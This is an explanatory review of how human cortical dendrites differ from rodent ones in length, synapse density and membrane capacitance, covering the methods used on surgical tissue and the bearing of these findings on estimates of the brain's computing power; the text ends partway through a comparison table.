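# How the dendrites of human cortical neurons differ from those of rodents, and what this means for estimates of the brain's computing power

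## Dendrites, and how living human brain tissue is studied

Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives signals from other neurons. They account for most of a neuron's surface and carry most of its synapses, the contacts where those signals arrive. Their shape and electrical properties govern how thousands of inputs combine to produce a spike, the brief electrical pulse that the neuron sends along its axon to other cells. Some dendrites do little more than add up their inputs, but others respond far more strongly to certain combinations than the sum would predict. A neuron with such dendrites can perform operations that, in simpler models, require a small network of cells.

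Almost all the evidence for this comes from rats and mice. Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues (2018) note in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* that the studies of what these nonlinear dendrites compute all used rodents. Most of the detailed models of how much one neuron computes are also based on rodents, and some estimates of the brain's computing power draw on those models. Human neurons are larger, and if they also work differently, a figure derived from rat cells could be wrong for the human brain. It is unclear whether the difference is big enough to matter.

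Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, argue that even a small difference per cell could add up to a significant advantage across the vast number of neurons in a brain. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, instead emphasizes how little the types of neuron and their electrical behaviour vary across mammals, although dendrites are longer in large-brained species.

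### The parts of a pyramidal neuron

The pyramidal neuron is the main excitatory neuron of the cortex ("excitatory" means that its output pushes other cells towards firing). Its cell body, or soma, is shaped roughly like a rounded pyramid. One thick apical dendrite rises from the top of the soma towards the surface of the brain. It gives off side branches, splits at a main fork, and ends near the surface in a group of thin branches called the tuft. Several shorter basal dendrites spread out around the soma. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, which are tiny protrusions on the dendrites. The axon begins close to the soma, and the output spike starts in the axon's first stretch.

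The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down. Most of the human recordings come from pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3, usually grouped as layer 2/3, and in layer 5, where the cells lie deeper and have longer apical dendrites. The two populations differ in their electrical behaviour even within one species, so a finding in one can't be assumed to hold in the other.

The distance between tuft and soma also separates two kinds of input. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), a review of dendritic physiology, reports that, broadly, basal dendrites receive mainly sensory signals, while the apical dendrite receives mainly feedback from other brain regions, which carries context. How strongly the tuft can influence the soma therefore determines how much context can alter a neuron's response to sensory signals.

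### How inputs add up, and why distant ones arrive weakened

At rest, the voltage inside a neuron is about 70 millivolts (mV) lower than outside. An active excitatory synapse opens channels that let positive ions in, which raises the voltage there for several milliseconds. Current then spreads along the branch in both directions. One synapse is almost never enough to trigger an output spike, but the effects of many synapses overlap and add. If they raise the voltage near the start of the axon past a threshold, the neuron fires an output spike.

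A dendrite behaves like a leaky cable. At every point, some of the current escapes through the membrane, and less remains to travel on. For a steady input to a long, uniform branch, the voltage falls off exponentially:

V(x) = V₀ · e^(−x/λ)

V₀ is the voltage at the input site, x the distance from it, and λ the length constant, the distance over which the voltage drops to about 37% of its starting value. The length constant depends on the branch itself:

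λ = √( (d/4) · (Rₘ/Rᵢ) )

Here d is the diameter of the branch, Rₘ is the resistance of a unit area of membrane, and Rᵢ is the resistivity of the fluid inside. Signals travel further in a branch that is thicker or has a less leaky membrane, but the length constant grows only with the square root of the diameter or membrane resistance, so a branch four times as thick has a length constant twice as long.

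An input that raises the local voltage by 10 mV will raise it by about 1.4 mV at a distance of two length constants and 0.5 mV at three. Doubling the distance squares the fraction of the signal that survives, so a dendrite that passes on 20% of a signal would pass on 4% if it were twice as long and otherwise the same. Longer human dendrites might also be thicker or have a different membrane, so this comparison may not hold for them. Real dendrites also taper, branch and end, so the actual voltages differ from those the formula gives. Brief signals fade faster than steady ones because some of the current goes into charging the membrane.

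Physiologists call this loss of voltage "attenuation". Where it is strong, parts of the tree are electrically isolated from each other and from the soma, a condition called "compartmentalization". An isolated branch has little direct effect on the cell's output, but its inputs can interact with little interference from the rest of the tree.

### Dendritic spikes and the rodent baseline

If voltage only spread passively, inputs to the tuft of a large neuron would have little effect on its output. But dendrites contain ion channels that open as the voltage rises and raise it further. When enough of them open together, they produce a dendritic spike, a self-amplifying event that begins in the dendrite. Three kinds of dendritic spike are relevant here, each with its own type of channel.

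Sodium spikes are the quickest, rising and decaying within milliseconds. According to Hu and colleagues, they are typically small and confined to a short stretch of dendrite, although the channels that produce them occur throughout the dendritic tree. They can strengthen a local signal even if they don't reach the soma.

NMDA spikes depend on the NMDA receptor, which sits at the synapse and passes current only when the transmitter glutamate has bound to it and the local voltage is already high enough to expel a magnesium ion that plugs its pore. A cluster of synapses active together on one branch can meet both conditions, and the current they admit then unplugs more receptors. *Synaptic integration and NMDA spikes in a layer 5 pyramidal neuron model* (Farinella, Gleeson and colleagues, 2011) gives a local voltage rise of about 40–50 mV lasting 50 to 100 milliseconds. Since the receptor needs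 glutamate, the spike stays close to the active synapses; Hu and colleagues put its spread at about 30 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre).

Calcium spikes are the broadest. They start in the apical dendrite, last tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and can spread far enough to drive the soma. Several NMDA spikes in the tuft can together trigger one.

If each branch can produce its own spike, a neuron looks more like a set of small adding devices feeding a final one than like a single adding device. The right size for these units is unsettled. Hu and colleagues note that models use units ranging from whole dendritic regions down to single spines.

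The standard account of how these events work together comes from layer 5 of the rat cortex. Input near the soma triggers one output spike. The spike leaves along the axon and also travels back up the apical dendrite as a backpropagating action potential, weakening as it goes. If feedback has raised the voltage in the tuft at about the same time, the combination can open the calcium channels and start a calcium spike. Its long pulse of current flows down to the soma and triggers several more output spikes in quick succession, called a burst. A burst thus signals that sensory input and context arrived together. *Axonal Computations*, a review, describes the process as reciprocal, because output spikes promote dendritic spikes, which promote further output spikes.

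Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018), in *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, reproduced the main step in rats before turning to human cells. Current injected near the main fork of a rat neuron, 536 µm from the soma, set off a wide dendritic spike together with a burst at the soma. To test whether bursts need the dendrite, they used an electrode to hold the apical dendrite's voltage fixed in eight recordings while they stimulated the soma. The soma still fired, but the bursts, which they defined as firing above 150 spikes per second, disappeared.

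This well-known baseline is narrow. Most of the work behind it used large layer 5 cells in the rat's somatosensory cortex, the region that handles touch, and Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found that the rat cells they studied, from the temporal cortex, were slightly more compact. The large cells also seem to make up a smaller share of layer 5 neurons in humans than in rodents. Moradi Chameh, Falby and colleagues (2023), in *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types*, report that neurons with axons leaving the forebrain, which broadly correspond to these large cells, make up 20–30% of excitatory layer 5 neurons in mice and 2–6% in humans.

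### From the operating theatre to the electrode

Researchers get living human cortex from tissue removed during brain surgery. When drugs fail to control epilepsy, surgeons may remove the area where seizures start. This area is often deep in the temporal lobe, in or near the hippocampus, and surgeons reach it by removing healthy-looking cortex, usually from the middle temporal gyrus on the side of the brain. Tumour operations yield similar samples. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* used such tissue from 46 patients, all of it from outside the seizure focus or tumour and normal on brain scans and under the microscope. Tissue from people who died without brain disease would avoid the effects of illness, but it is usually too deteriorated for studying how neurons function.

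The first recordings from inside neurons in such tissue date from 1976. Direct recordings from the dendrites came four decades later. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues published on layer 5 in 2018, and *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reported that layer 2/3 dendrites produce a calcium spike that shrinks as input grows.

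The tissue must be prepared quickly, before its cells die. In the 2018 study, the team put it in ice-cold, oxygenated solution within about three minutes of removal and took it to the laboratory, which took 20 to 35 minutes. They cut it into blocks about 3 mm across, then used a vibrating blade to cut slices 300 µm thick. They sliced at right angles to the brain's surface, parallel to the apical dendrites, to keep as much of each dendrite as possible in one slice. The slices were ready after half an hour near body temperature, and human cells remained usable for up to 34 hours.

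In patch-clamp recording, an experimenter presses a fine-tipped glass pipette against a cell, seals it to the membrane and breaks through with suction. The experimenter can then inject current and measure the resulting voltage, or hold the voltage fixed and measure the current needed to do so. With one pipette on the soma and another on the dendrite, the experimenter can inject current at one site and measure how much of the voltage change reaches the other. The two recordings also show where a spike began, because the voltage rises there first. If a spike persists when a drug blocks sodium channels but disappears when a drug blocks calcium channels, it is a calcium spike.

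Dendrites are much harder to record from than somas. Human layer 2/3 dendrites are so thin that Gidon and colleagues needed finer pipettes for them, and the resistance between the pipette and the cell interior was 40–200 megaohms, compared with 12–20 at the soma. Injecting current through that resistance adds an error to the measured voltage, which they had to subtract, partly during the recording and partly afterwards.

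Researchers use two-photon microscopy to study the parts of dendrites that electrodes cannot reach. A pulsed infrared laser excites dye only at its point of focus, which gives sharp images inside a slice. One dye shows the cell's shape, which helps researchers place the second pipette. Another glows more brightly when it binds calcium, so a flash in a thin branch shows that a spike reached it. This calcium signal is slower than the voltage and measures it only indirectly.

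### What surgical tissue can and cannot show

Every patient who provides tissue is ill, and most are on medication. The five patients in *Dendritic-branching angles of pyramidal neurons of the human cerebral cortex* had lived with epilepsy for 10 to 29 years, had seizures at rates from daily to twice a month, and took different drugs. Moradi Chameh and colleagues are somewhat reassured by older studies in which researchers looked for abnormal "epileptic neurons" in such tissue and mostly found ordinary ones. But much of that work used rodent cells as the healthy control. Researchers now make the same kind of comparison and interpret the differences as differences between species. When the groups differ in both species and disease, the comparison alone cannot separate the effects of the two. The older recordings were also made before anyone had recorded from a human dendrite.

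Comparing tumour tissue with epilepsy tissue helps somewhat in judging whether a finding depends on epilepsy. Gidon and colleagues found their calcium spike in four cells from three tumour patients, in cortical areas outside the temporal lobe, so the spike doesn't seem to require epilepsy or to be limited to that lobe. Four cells are too few to establish whether it is equally common in tumour and epilepsy patients, and a brain with a tumour isn't a healthy control.

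Most of the samples come from the temporal lobe. All of the 2018 human layer 5 data came from its front part, so Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues recorded from the rat's temporal association cortex instead of the better-known touch area. They used adults of both species (patients aged 20 to 42 and rats aged three to seven months) because dendritic properties change as an animal matures.

Human tissue is also transported before slicing, whereas a rat's brain is normally sliced right away. To test whether this matters, the same team kept rat tissue for 25 minutes in the cooler used for the human samples, and found no change in how excitable the dendrites were. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport‐related effects on intrinsic and synaptic properties of human cortical neurons*, compared slices recorded at a hospital in Aachen with slices driven some 40 km to a second laboratory. Firing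 patterns were largely unchanged, but the transported layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons rested at a higher voltage, needed less current to fire, and had fewer spines on parts of the apical dendrite. This does not overturn the rat result, because the 2026 study transported ready-cut slices near room temperature rather than chilled blocks, and a different person recorded at each site.

Travel made layer 2/3 cells easier to excite, which suggests the direction of any artefact. Human layer 5 cells were harder to excite than those of rats, so damage in transit is a less likely explanation for that difference. It is harder to rule out for the layer 2/3 dendrites studied by Gidon and colleagues, because these appeared *more* excitable than rodent ones and were compared with published rodent recordings.

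Slicing brain tissue cuts off branches of neurons whose dendrites spread in every direction, because a slice is only 300 µm thick. A layer 5 apical dendrite, about 2 mm long, can also easily extend outside the slice. *Diversity amongst human cortical pyramidal neurons revealed via their sag currents* describes this truncation as common and unavoidable. A cut cell has less membrane through which current can leak, so the same input produces a larger voltage change, and human cells are likely to lose more membrane because they are bigger. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues controlled for cut branches and time since slicing, and found that neither explained the dendritic properties they measured.

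Sample sizes are small throughout this research. In *What makes the human brain special*, van Loo, Bak and colleagues list scarce tissue and variation between patients among the main obstacles to reproducing results. Of the 200 neurons that Qi and colleagues recorded, 112 passed quality control. In the 2018 study, an important measurement of ion channels far out on the dendrite used 34 patches of membrane from two patients. Cells from one person share that person's age, illness and drugs, so the number of patients often matters more than the number of cells. The usual statistical tests treat every recording as independent, which makes such results look more certain than they are.

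The hardest limitation to overcome is that a slice lacks the activity of a working brain. In a living cortex, thousands of synapses are active at any time. Their open channels make the membrane leakier, which shortens the length constant, while chemicals such as noradrenaline alter how readily dendrites spike. Most slice experiments replace this activity with a steady current from one pipette. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues accept that synaptic input and chemical modulation might compensate in the living brain for the isolation they measured in slices. As of 2020, nobody had recorded from a dendrite in a living human brain. Fişek and Häusser expected serious practical and ethical obstacles to doing so, and proposed using macaques and marmosets for experiments that cannot be done in human patients.

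## Anatomy: the size of human dendritic trees and the number of their synapses

Brain slices are unusually quiet, but this doesn't affect anatomical comparisons, because a dendrite's length doesn't depend on activity in the cortex around it. Measurements can still be wrong because slicing cuts off branches, and this accounts for part of the disagreement about how large human neurons are.

### Length, branching and thickness

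Most measurements begin with a patch-clamp recording. The pipette contains biocytin, a small molecule that spreads through the cell during the recording. The researchers then preserve the slice, stain the biocytin dark and trace each branch under a microscope, using software that stores the branch's position and thickness. The total dendritic length is the sum of the branch lengths.

Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Of mice and men*, brought together tracings from several laboratories and compared 235 human with 38 mouse pyramidal neurons from layer 2/3. The human trees were about twice as long. These are the means and standard deviations:

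| Layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons | Human | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Total dendritic length | 11.6 ± 5.5 mm | 5.5 ± 2.2 mm |
| Apical dendrite | 6.0 ± 2.6 mm | 2.5 ± 1.0 mm |
| Basal dendrites | 5.6 ± 3.9 mm | 3.0 ± 1.5 mm |
| Reach from the soma | 692 ± 272 µm | 349 ± 96 µm |
| Apical branches | 54 ± 21 | 36 ± 11 |
| Basal branches | 61 ± 34 | 46 ± 19 |

Human dendritic trees have about 40% more branches than mouse trees, and the branches are longer. Dividing mean total length by mean number of branches gives roughly 100 µm per branch in humans and 67 µm in mice.

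The human lengths vary widely, with a standard deviation nearly half the mean, and a small human neuron can have less dendrite than a large mouse one. Some of this variation is real, because cells deeper in the cortex have further to go to reach the surface and tend to have larger trees. Some of it probably comes from slicing. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (Goriounova and colleagues) excluded cells with major cuts and reported a mean of 14.7 mm, with a standard deviation of 4 mm, from 72 neurons in layers 2 to 4. That is almost twice what studies of post-mortem tissue had reported. The paper attributes the gap to differences in method, since the older studies used thinner slices, some measured only the basal dendrites, and the traditional Golgi stain makes it harder to tell which branch belongs to which cell. Because human cells are likely to lose more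 dendrite in slicing than mouse cells, a human-to-mouse ratio of two may be too low. The paper cites an earlier comparison by the same group that found a ratio of three.

Human dendrites are longer partly because the human cortex is thicker. According to the review *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, the cortex is more than 2.5 mm thick in humans and about 1.2 mm in mice, so a human apical dendrite has to be longer to reach the top layer. But the basal dendrites are also nearly twice as long, even though they don't go to the surface.

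It is less clear whether this is peculiar to humans or a result of having a big brain, as Mahon suggests. Earlier work that Goriounova and colleagues cite found human layer 2/3 trees to be three times as large as those of both macaques and mice. Brain size alone does not easily explain this, because a macaque's brain is far larger than a mouse's.

Near the soma, human dendrites are almost twice as thick as mouse dendrites, but beyond about 150 µm their thickness is similar. Doubling the thickness extends the length constant by only about 40%, and here only over the first stretch. A thicker trunk also draws more current from the thin branches that join it, which lowers the voltage at the junction. Tore, Monni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* that long dendrites and thick trunks together leave the far branches more isolated from the soma.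 Diameter also affects how easily a branch produces an NMDA spike.

The twofold difference applies to one part of the brain and one rodent. Tore and colleagues collected dendritic lengths for the hippocampus, which is important for memory. In its CA1 region, pyramidal neurons average 18.6 mm of dendrite in humans, 12.9 mm in rats and 3.7 mm in mice, so the human length is five times that of the mouse but only 1.4 times that of the rat. In the neighbouring CA3 region, the averages are 12.5, 7.5 and 6.5 mm. The measured difference between humans and "rodents" can therefore vary greatly with the choice of rodent.

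The CA3 result is also in dispute. Butola, Robert and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Distal Signaling in Human Hippocampal Neurons despite Lower Intrinsic Excitability*, counted the dendrites crossing rings spaced 10 µm apart around each soma. They too found larger and more complex trees in human CA1 than in mouse CA1, but in CA3 the mouse trees were more complex. All 11 patients had temporal lobe epilepsy, which often damages the hippocampus, so disease is a greater concern here than in healthy-looking cortex. The CA3 samples showed no scarring, however, so visible damage doesn't explain the conflict.

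### Sparser cells, more tightly connected groups

Neurons are more widely spaced in the human cortex than in the mouse cortex. Kanari and colleagues give a density of about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre for the human temporal cortex and 137,600 for the mouse. By their calculation, a human layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron is about 21 µm from its nearest pyramidal neighbour, compared with 11.5 µm in the mouse. If the trees were the same size in both species, far fewer human dendrites and axons would come close enough to connect.

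To test whether human trees are just enlarged mouse trees, the team reduced each tree to a list of number pairs (b, t), one for each branch, where b is the distance from the soma at which the branch starts and t the distance at which it ends. Human trees had more long branches that start fairly near the soma and extend far out. The difference was greatest between 200 and 500 µm from the soma. The paper's term for this is "higher perisomatic density", meaning more branches around the cell body.

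The average mouse tree reaches only 349 µm from its soma, so a larger tree will have more branches at 400 µm simply because it is larger. The team therefore tried to turn the mouse lists into human ones by scaling them. They first multiplied every distance by the same factor, which turns (b, t) into (αb, αt), and then used separate factors for the starts and the ends, giving (αb, βt). Neither version reproduced the human pattern well, so the trees differ in shape as well as size.

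*Structural and functional specializations of human fast-spiking neurons support fast cortical signaling* compared a type of inhibitory cell in humans and mice and found that the human dendritic trees were longer (a median of 3.5 mm, compared with 2.1 mm in mice) but less complex.

To see how the shapes affect a network, Kanari and colleagues built simulated columns of layer 2/3, with about 10,600 pyramidal neurons in the human column and 14,400 in the mouse column. They recorded a possible contact wherever an axon passed within 2 µm of a dendrite, then deleted contacts at random until about 4% of all possible connections remained. They then looked for directed simplices, which are groups of neurons in which every pair is connected and all the connections run in a consistent order from a first cell to a last. The largest groups had 13 neurons in the human column and 10 in the mouse column,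 and the human column had about three times as many groups overall, even though each human cell received fewer connections on average (538, compared with 712).

The human column was more than four times as thick as the mouse column, so many of its cells were too far apart to connect. With the overall share of connections fixed at 4%, more of them had to link near neighbours, and that alone should produce more tight groups. To control for this, the team simulated a column with human thickness, cell density and axons, but with mouse dendrites enlarged to human length. The counts for its pyramidal neurons closely matched those of the mouse, which is fairly good evidence that the branching pattern matters within the simulation.

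It may not matter as much in a real brain, because the simulation treats nearness as the only condition for a connection, and real connections depend on more than that. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, found that certain pairs of human neurons share many more synapses than random contact would produce, in one case more than 50. Many of the human axons available to Kanari and colleagues were also incomplete, and the team had to fill its simulated columns with slightly altered copies of about 500 traced cells. They caution against comparing their connection counts directly with those of real circuits.

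More branches might also let one neuron store more. Kanari and colleagues estimated this with an older model in which a cell stores information through its choice of which inputs contact which branches. Suppose there are d possible inputs and m branches with k synapses each, or s = mk synapses in all. If the cell only adds up its inputs, their grouping makes no difference, and the capacity in bits is

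C = 2 log₂ [(s + d − 1) choose s]

If each branch applies its own nonlinear function, the grouping counts as well:

C = 2 log₂ [(F + m − 1) choose m], where F = (k + d − 1) choose k

F is the number of different ways to fill one branch. With three inputs and two branches of two synapses each, the adding cell can distinguish 15 arrangements and the nonlinear cell can distinguish 21. For example, if A and B are two of the inputs, one A and one B on each branch gives the same total as two As on one branch and two Bs on the other, so only the nonlinear cell can respond differently to the two arrangements.

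The model's capacity estimate depends on m. As Kanari and colleagues point out, m is the number of independent subunits, not the number of branches visible under a microscope. Tracing a dendritic tree cannot show how many of its branches work independently, so the anatomy supports a higher capacity only if the extra branches are also electrically separate.

### More synapses, or more widely spaced ones?

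Human dendritic trees are twice as long as those of rodents, but reconstructions from electron microscopy, which can resolve individual synapses, suggest a much smaller difference in the number of synapses. Goriounova and colleagues repeat an older claim that human neurons also have twice as many synapses, and a common older figure for a human layer 2/3 neuron is 15,000 to 30,000.

Loomba and colleagues (2022), in *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex*, reconstructed tissue from two people who had surgery for tumours, one macaque and five mouse samples. They chose tumour patients rather than epilepsy patients because years of epilepsy drugs might alter synapses. They estimated that pyramidal neurons receive about 15,000 synaptic inputs each in humans, only 25% more than the 12,000 in mice. The largest change they found was in the connections between inhibitory cells, which had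 expanded about tenfold.

Human neurons can have longer dendritic trees without having many more synapses because their synapses are further apart. Kanari and colleagues use densities of 0.88 synapses per micrometre of dendrite in humans and 2.15 in mice. At these densities, a mouse tree of 5.5 mm has about 11,800 synapses. A human tree has about 10,200 if it is 11.6 mm long, or 12,900 if it is 14.7 mm long, the length Goriounova and colleagues measured in more complete cells. The densities come from Loomba and colleagues, so this calculation isn't an independent check on their totals, but it shows that the separately measured lengths are roughly compatible with them. A human tree would need to be 34 mm long to hold 30,000 synapses at this density.

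Shapson-Coe and colleagues' reconstruction of a slab of temporal cortex from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy provides a separate check. The slab was just over a cubic millimetre and contained 16,087 neurons. Software identified about 150 million synapses, or 153 million after correction for its known errors. The slab was only 170 µm thick, so few neurons had their whole dendritic tree inside it, and the team could not simply count the synapses on each one. But dendrites that enter from cells outside the slab should roughly offset those that leave, so dividing synapses by neurons gives a reasonable average, about 9,500. Even if all the synapses were on the 10,531 spiny neurons, most of them pyramidal, the average would be 14,500. An estimate of 15,000 therefore looks rather high for a typical human pyramidal neuron, and 30,000 looks plausible only for unusually large ones.

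Older estimates of synapse density imply far more synapses per neuron. Kanari and colleagues use 1.18 billion synapses per cubic millimetre for human cortex, about eight times the density in the slab. Dividing this by their neuron density gives about 46,000 synapses per neuron. The slab includes some white matter, which has few synapses, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The measured dendrite lengths also suggest a lower number. At 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre and 11.6 mm of dendrite each, a cubic millimetre would contain about 300 metres of dendrite, enough for about 260 million synapses at the human spacing. Cut branches and dendrites passing through from other layers would add to this, but the total would have to more than quadruple to reach 1.18 billion.

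This also casts doubt on a result in *Of mice and men* that seems to show similar lengths of dendrite per cubic millimetre in the two species, 1,340 metres in humans and 1,240 in mice. Kanari and colleagues calculated these lengths by dividing the number of synapses per unit volume by the number per micrometre of dendrite. If their figure for synapses per volume is too high, so is the length.

Studies of other brain regions also found sparser synapses in primates than in rodents. *Three-dimensional synaptic organization of the human hippocampal CA1 field* reports 0.67 synapses per cubic micrometre in human CA1, while similar methods had given between 1.7 and 2.5 in rodents. In the visual cortex, Wildenberg, Rosen and colleagues found that primate neurons have fewer synapses per cell than mouse neurons, according to the University of Chicago. Mahon's review lists spine density among the features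 that increase in large-brained species, but the electron microscope data don't support that for the human and mouse neurons compared here.

So the longer human tree mainly has more widely spaced synapses, with perhaps a modest increase in their number. A 30 µm stretch of dendrite, about the length over which an NMDA spike spreads, would hold about 65 synapses in a mouse and 26 in a human. With fewer synapses close together, a human branch would be less able to start such a spike unless each synapse had a stronger effect.

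There is some evidence that individual human synapses differ from those of other species. Kanari and colleagues describe human spines as thicker and longer. Spines also add a lot of membrane. To account for this, Goriounova and colleagues raised the charge-storing capacity of the dendrites by 84% in their models of human neurons. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a comparative review, reports that excitatory terminals in human layer 5 have larger stores of transmitter than those measured in other species.

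The best numbers come from synapses that pyramidal neurons make on inhibitory cells. *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release* found a similar number of contacts per connection in humans (3.3) and rats (2.9), but an average of 6.2 release sites per contact in humans and 1.6 in rats. A release site is a spot where the terminal can discharge one packet of transmitter. Tore and colleagues report that the area of membrane where release happens was also nearly twice as large in humans, at 0.077 µm² compared with 0.041 µm² in rats. The ratio may be different for synapses on pyramidal dendrites, but counting synapses alone could still understate how much input a human neuron receives.

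### Dendrite size and intelligence test scores

If larger trees help a neuron compute, people with larger trees might do better on mental tests. Goriounova and colleagues looked for such a link in 25 patients, using the 72 neurons described above. The patients had taken a standard IQ test, usually within a week of surgery, and the researchers who traced the cells did not know the scores. The team averaged the total dendritic length of each patient's available cells and compared it with the patient's score. The correlation was 0.51, so length accounted statistically for 26% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between the number of branch points and IQ was 0.46.

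The correlation of 0.51 is sizeable, but it comes from only 25 patients. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be anything from weak to very strong. Another weakness is that half of the patients contributed no more than two neurons, even though cells in the same piece of cortex can differ greatly in size.

Illness could also produce a correlation between dendrites and intelligence without any direct link between them. Of the 46 patients in the full study, 34 had scores below 100, the population average, and all but five were taking antiepileptic drugs. Severe epilepsy can lower test scores, and if it also stunts dendrites, patients with smaller dendrites will tend to score lower. Goriounova and colleagues found that their measurements did not correlate with age at onset, seizure frequency or length of illness, and did not differ between patient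 groups. That is somewhat reassuring, but in a sample of 25 a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect of disease could easily go unnoticed. Moradi Chameh and colleagues cite a study in which the shape of human neurons was unrelated to the cause, severity or duration of disease, but *Clinical parameters affect the structure and function of superficial pyramidal neurons* (Lenz, Kruse and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinical factors do make a difference.

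Even a correlation free of such problems would not establish the direction of cause, since a demanding education might enlarge dendrites. It would also concern differences among people, which may have a different basis from differences between people and mice.

Goriounova and colleagues do propose a mechanism. When an output spike begins in the axon, a large dendritic tree quickly draws current away from that point, and in models this makes the start of the spike steeper. A neuron with steeper spikes can time them more precisely to rapid changes in its input. The researchers built a computer model of each of the 72 neurons and fed it inputs that rose and fell at increasing frequencies. The models of smaller cells could follow inputs up to around 200 cycles per second, while some models of larger cells could follow them up to 400 or 500. Dendritic length accounted for 16% of the variation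 in this limit. All the models had the same ion channels and membrane, so the differences came entirely from the shapes of the trees.

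## Membrane properties: does the human cell compensate for its size?

Human layer 2/3 dendrites are about twice as long as those of mice, so signals from their far ends should reach the soma later and weaker. The cell could partly compensate if its membrane stored less charge or contained different ion channels. Researchers have reported both in layer 2/3, but they disagree about the stored charge, and the findings in layer 5 differ.

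### The length constant and the time constant

The length constant λ describes how far a steady voltage spreads along a dendrite. The time constant τ describes how quickly the voltage responds to a current:

τ = Rₘ · Cₘ

Rₘ is again the resistance of a unit area of membrane. Cₘ, the specific membrane capacitance, is the charge that a square centimetre of membrane stores per volt, in microfarads (µF). In a cell small enough to have the same voltage throughout, a steady current brings the voltage 63% of the way to its final value after one time constant.

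A dendrite with a diameter d of 4 µm, a specific membrane resistance Rₘ of 20,000 Ω·cm² and an internal resistivity Rᵢ of 150 Ω·cm has a length constant of about 1.15 mm, from √((d/4) · (Rₘ/Rᵢ)) = √(0.0001 cm × 133 cm). With the usual capacitance of 1 µF/cm², its membrane time constant τ is 20 milliseconds (ms). Halving the capacitance reduces τ to 10 ms.

Lowering the capacitance doesn't change how far a steady voltage spreads, because the length constant λ doesn't depend on capacitance. It does help brief signals, which lose less of their charge to the membrane along the way. In *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*, Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues (2025) explain that the peak of a brief signal in a long uniform branch eventually settles to a speed of 2λ/τ, where τ is the membrane time constant. In this example, the speed is 0.12 metres per second, and halving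 the capacitance raises it to 0.23 metres per second.

### Do human membranes store less charge?

Physiologists have long treated a capacitance of 1 µF/cm² as nearly universal for biological membranes. In *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons*, Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues (2016) estimated a mean of 0.47 µF/cm² for six layer 2/3 cells from the human temporal cortex, compared with 1.09 for four mouse cells. They injected a 2 ms pulse of current into the soma of each cell fifty times and averaged the responses. They then traced the cell, built a computer model with its shape, and adjusted Rₘ, Cₘ and Rᵢ to find the best match between the model's voltage and the recording.

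A fit of this kind will underestimate capacitance if the tracing or the allowance for spines makes the estimated membrane area too large. The team therefore also measured capacitance directly. They pulled out a cell's nucleus wrapped in a small ball of membrane, called a nucleated patch, changed the voltage by 5 mV and recorded the current that charged the membrane. They calculated the ball's area from its diameter under the microscope. Five human patches averaged 0.51 µF/cm² and seven mouse patches averaged 0.83 µF/cm². The difference between species was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the two methods gave very similar human values.

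HCN channels, some of which are open at rest, could also distort the fit. When Eyal and colleagues added them to the models at the density known from rat layer 5 cells, the best-fitting capacitance rose to about 0.76. But these models poorly matched the first few milliseconds of the response, when capacitance has the most influence.

Low membrane capacitance would help a large cell considerably. In a model of one human neuron, Eyal and colleagues found that reducing capacitance from 0.9 to 0.45 µF/cm² nearly doubled the voltage that a distant synapse produced at the soma. The delay between the tuft and the soma fell from 39 to 20 ms. About 100 synapses active together gave the cell a 50% chance of firing, compared with 170 at the higher capacitance.

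These simulations changed only the capacitance, which halves the time constant. The real human cells had about the same time constant as the mouse cells (16.5 and 16.1 ms), because their membrane was also less leaky. This changes the worked example:

| Membrane | Rₘ (Ω·cm²) | Cₘ (µF/cm²) | λ (mm) | τ (ms) | 2λ/τ (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual values | 20,000 | 1.0 | 1.15 | 20 | 0.12 |
| Half the capacitance | 20,000 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 10 | 0.23 |
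| Half the capacitance, twice the resistance | 40,000 | 0.5 | 1.63 | 20 | 0.16 |

With both changes, a signal travels about 40% faster rather than twice as fast, but a steady voltage spreads further. The period over which the cell adds up its inputs stays the same. Tore and colleagues write that low capacitance shortens this period, but that is true only if the resistance does not rise to match.

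Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues tested the idea in layer 5. They measured a membrane capacitance of about 0.9 µF/cm² in nucleated patches from both humans and rats. They also injected currents shaped like synaptic input into the dendrites, and the resulting voltage fell by half over 417 µm in humans and 408 µm in rats. If human capacitance were much lower and nothing else differed, these brief signals should have spread further in the human cells. The team saw no sign that human layer 5 cells compensate for their length.

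The two studies could both be right if the layers differ, but later measurements in layer 2/3 make this less likely. Oláh and colleagues pulled patches from 19 human and 20 rat cells in layer 2/3 and found average membrane capacitances of 0.99 and 1.09 µF/cm², which did not differ significantly (p = 0.06). The reported spread gives a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 0.22 µF/cm² for the difference, so the human value could be up to a fifth lower than the rat value, but not half of it. Oláh and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Gooch and colleagues that found no difference in layer 2/3.

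But when Oláh and colleagues fitted models to whole cells, the human value was low again:

| Study | Layer | Method | Human (µF/cm²) | Rodent (µF/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyal and colleagues | 2/3 | Model fit | 0.47 (6 cells) | 1.09 (4 mouse cells) |
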